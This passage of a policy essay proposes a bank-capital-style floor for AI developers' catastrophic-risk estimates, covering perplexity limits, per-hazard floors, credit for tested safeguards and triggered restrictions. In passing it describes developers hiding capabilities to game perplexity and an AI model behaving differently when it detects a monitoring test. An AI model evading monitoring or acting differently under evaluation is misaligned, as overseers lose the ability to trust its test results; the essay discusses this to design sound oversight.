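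| AI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A schedule based on loss alone would treat the first three as equally risky and GPT-4.5 as riskier than o3, which outscored it by 12 points. It would also give developers a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe.

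The gap is large among other developers' AI models too. Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a given perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this type. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a schedule that linked risk to perplexity and went unchanged for a year would miss about half of that year's gains.

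A developer could also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an AI model that always gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules.

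Comparing companies is harder still because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores depend on the test data and on how each AI model divides text into pieces. OpenAI and Anthropic have used different data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

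Kaplan's objection is strong against a schedule that uses only perplexity, but much weaker against one that also uses other measures. According to Kaplan, a low loss is good evidence that an AI model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that it is weak. The schedule could therefore move a model into a higher risk class for a low loss but never move it down for a high one. It could treat compute and capability tests the same way and assign the model the highest class that any of these measures gives. GPT-4.5 might then be placed in a high class because of its loss, and o3 because of its test scores. A developer would have to game every input to get a lower class.

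Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with a capability index, tests of whether AI models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are better indicators than perplexity of the danger from AI models used internally. But they come from the developer's own records, so their reliability depends on that of the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to place inside the company.

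The regulator would have to review the classes often, whatever the inputs. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If each risk class covered a loss range of 0.05, the frontier would have taken more than two years to cross one at the old pace, but would take about four months at the new one.

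### Separate floors for separate hazards

Basel III applies one floor to a bank's total risk-weighted assets. If an AI floor also applied only to the total, a candid estimate of one hazard could keep the total above the floor even when the estimate for another was very low. The figures in this table are invented and give chances per million per year, with k at 10%.

| Hazard | Developer | Schedule | Floor | Counted with separate floors |
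|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Hacking | 400 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Misaligned AI | 5 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 415 | 4,000 | 400 | 700 |

A single floor of 400 has no effect because the developer's total is 415, even though the developer's misalignment figure is 1/400 of the schedule's. Separate floors raise the total to 700.

A single floor makes more sense for a bank than for AI because the same capital can absorb a loss on any of the bank's loans. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses does nothing to stop hacking, so an AI regulator has to know which hazard is behind a high figure. Adding hazards together can also mislead when one might kill 50 people and another 50 million.

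The regulator would still need a limit on the total risk across hazards, or a developer could stay just below the limit for every hazard. It should also add up the risk across a developer's AI models, or a company could keep each figure low by splitting its business among more models. Five models with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each have a combined risk of about 1 in 2,000.

Some hazards are much harder to estimate than others, which is an argument for a lower k where the schedule is least reliable. But misalignment would then get the weakest floor because people understand it least. The regulator could offset this by using the cautious end of the experts' range for such hazards instead of the median.

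Developers may also leave a hazard out, as Anthropic did in August when it gave no rating for hacking. The regulator could then count the schedule's full figure for that hazard, which is 1,000 per million for hacking in the table. The figure for an omitted hazard would then always be at least as high as a low estimate.

### Credit for safeguards that work

While a floor binds, a developer gains nothing by making its AI model safer, just as a bank gains nothing from choosing safer loans. In the single-hazard example, the counted risk stays at 1 in 10,000 whether the true risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million. To keep a reward for safety work, the schedule itself should give credit for safeguards that someone independent has tested:

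Counted risk = max(developer's figure, k × schedule's figure × share of attacks that get through)

Suppose outside testers try 200 times to get dangerous help and succeed 20 times. The observed share is 10%, but the developer may have been lucky, so the regulator multiplies the floor by the upper 95% confidence limit, about 14%. This lowers the floor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70,000. If the testers had succeeded in 2 of only 20 tries, the observed share would still be 10%, but the upper limit would be 28% and the floor about 1 in 35,000. The developer can therefore lower its floor both by improving its safeguards and by letting outsiders test them more thoroughly.

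Mehta instead counts hours of testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In the worked example, 1,200 hours by the developer's own team count as 360, and 80 hours by a government institute with limited access count as 32. With the remaining hours included, the total falls from 1,680 to 588, below the required 1,000. Giving in-house testing less weight is sensible, but a developer could buy more hours without fixing anything. Mehta's proposal also scores how consistently an AI model behaves under attack, and such results are a better basis for credit.

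Real attackers may be more patient or skilled than the testers, so the regulator should cap the credit it gives for safeguards, perhaps at a factor of ten. It should also test a developer's safeguards together rather than multiply their separate results, since one fault can disable several. The credit should apply only where the safeguards run. Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors' traffic for almost a year, and attackers who find such a gap will send all their requests through it.

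Credit for monitoring against misalignment is harder to justify. The equivalent test measures how many of an AI model's harmful actions the developer's monitoring catches, but a model that detects the test may behave differently during it. Until testers can rule this out, the credit should be small.

### What a higher figure should trigger

A bank with higher risk-weighted assets must hold more capital. An AI developer with a higher counted risk could face several consequences, but most of the financial ones do little to prevent the harm.

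| Consequence | Before a catastrophe | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Makes risk somewhat more expensive | Pays for losses, up to the amount held |
| Insurance | Insurer may demand precautions | Pays for losses, up to the policy limit |
| Fee | Makes risk more expensive, can fund testing | Pays nothing unless the money goes into a fund |
| Security duties | Make theft and sabotage harder | Little |
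| Limits on release or use | Reduce the number of ways to cause harm | May limit further damage |

Capital also fits AI badly for a technical reason. The Basel formula for loans is meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. If a developer's only large risk is a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, that standard requires no capital for it. If the chance rises just above 1 in 1,000, the standard requires enough capital to cover the whole loss. Banks avoid this jump because they have thousands of loans, so their losses vary more smoothly.

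More importantly, capital can cover a bank's losses and make its creditors whole, but it cannot undo the harm that a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic does to its victims. Mehta adds that central banks can lend to a failing financial system, whereas nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control.

Insurance has an advantage over capital because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a premium of $5 million for $50 billion of cover would imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of a full payout, and the regulator could use this figure to check its schedule. Trout argues that insurers can also reduce harm by monitoring developers and refusing to cover careless ones. But insured companies have less reason to be careful, and insurers sometimes charge too little to win business. Trout therefore favors requiring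 insurance only for catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

The largest losses would remain uncovered. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but regards much larger ones as almost uninsurable. It also expects insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, one of the main hazards here. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds with a surcharge on each developer's interest rate, based on an independent index of its safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, but the bonds would still pay out only after the harm.

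A fee equal to the expected damage would be small. For a catastrophe that costs $50 billion, a counted risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a fee of $5 million a year, and the developer's own estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives $500,000. Neither amount would change the plans of a company with billions in revenue. But five fees of $5 million would pay for 50 analysts at $500,000 each, roughly the staff needed to review five developers every quarter.

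Security duties and limits on release should be the main consequences because they take effect before harm occurs. The thresholds in this invented scale could apply to each hazard.

| Counted risk per year | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Regular reporting |
| 1 in 100,000 to just below 1 in 10,000 | Outside tests every quarter, security against criminal groups |
| 1 in 10,000 to just below 1 in 1,000 | Release only to vetted users, security against state-backed attackers |
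| 1 in 1,000 or above | No release or wider internal use until the regulator agrees |

The developer in the single-hazard example would face only quarterly tests and basic security if the regulator accepted its own figure or gave it the credit for safeguards. At a risk figure of 1 in 10,000, it could release its AI model only to vetted users. The same restriction would apply with k at 72.5%, so the scale does not need precise figures.

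Developers near a threshold would try hard to get below it, as banks may do with the EU's relief for borrowers with a PD of up to 0.5%. Gradual consequences reduce this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training before they use a frontier-advancing AI model for their own research, according to Faisal. The wait could grow with the counted risk, say by 30 days for each factor of ten above 1 in 100,000. It would be 30 days at 1 in 10,000 and 39 days at 1 in 5,000, so a slightly lower estimate would shorten the wait by only a few days. A delay of this length is feasible, since in late November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next AI model by six weeks.

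Limits on release can let powerful AI models and unused research build up inside companies. Larsen and colleagues warn that under perplexity limits, someone could steal the unused advances, or a developer could catch up very quickly once the limit ends. They think the time gained is probably still worth these risks. Under a floor, security duties should start as soon as a developer has trained an AI model, because it could be stolen before release.

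A regulator also needs the power to enforce its limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal for civil penalties that would be linked to a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Mehta warns, however, that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or punish companies it dislikes. He suggests legal limits on the use of the data, access to the courts, and regulatory powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

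### Competition between countries

A strict floor in one country could lead developers to move their training and internal research to another. The country could apply the floor to every AI model sold in its market, wherever it was trained, as the EU does with its AI Act. But that would give it little control over models that foreign companies use only internally. Chip export controls could reach some of those companies, though only a few countries could impose such controls effectively.

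AI developers would complain about looser rules abroad, as banks already do, and their complaints would probably have more effect because governments see AI as a source of military power as well as profit. But an AI catastrophe that starts in a country with loose rules can harm people everywhere, so other governments have a stronger reason to object to those rules than they do when a foreign bank holds too little capital.

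Mehta does not expect every country to join but thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. As with the Basel rules, national authorities would apply a shared minimum standard. The proposal would spare small developers most of the paperwork, so only companies near the frontier would have much reason to consider moving to another country.

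The EU's reliefs weaken the output floor while leaving its headline percentage unchanged, which suggests that countries should share one schedule for AI risk figures rather than set their own. Each government could still choose its own k and its own consequences. A country that wanted to attract developers with a k of 1% would have to do so openly, and its neighbors could decide whether to accept AI models approved there.
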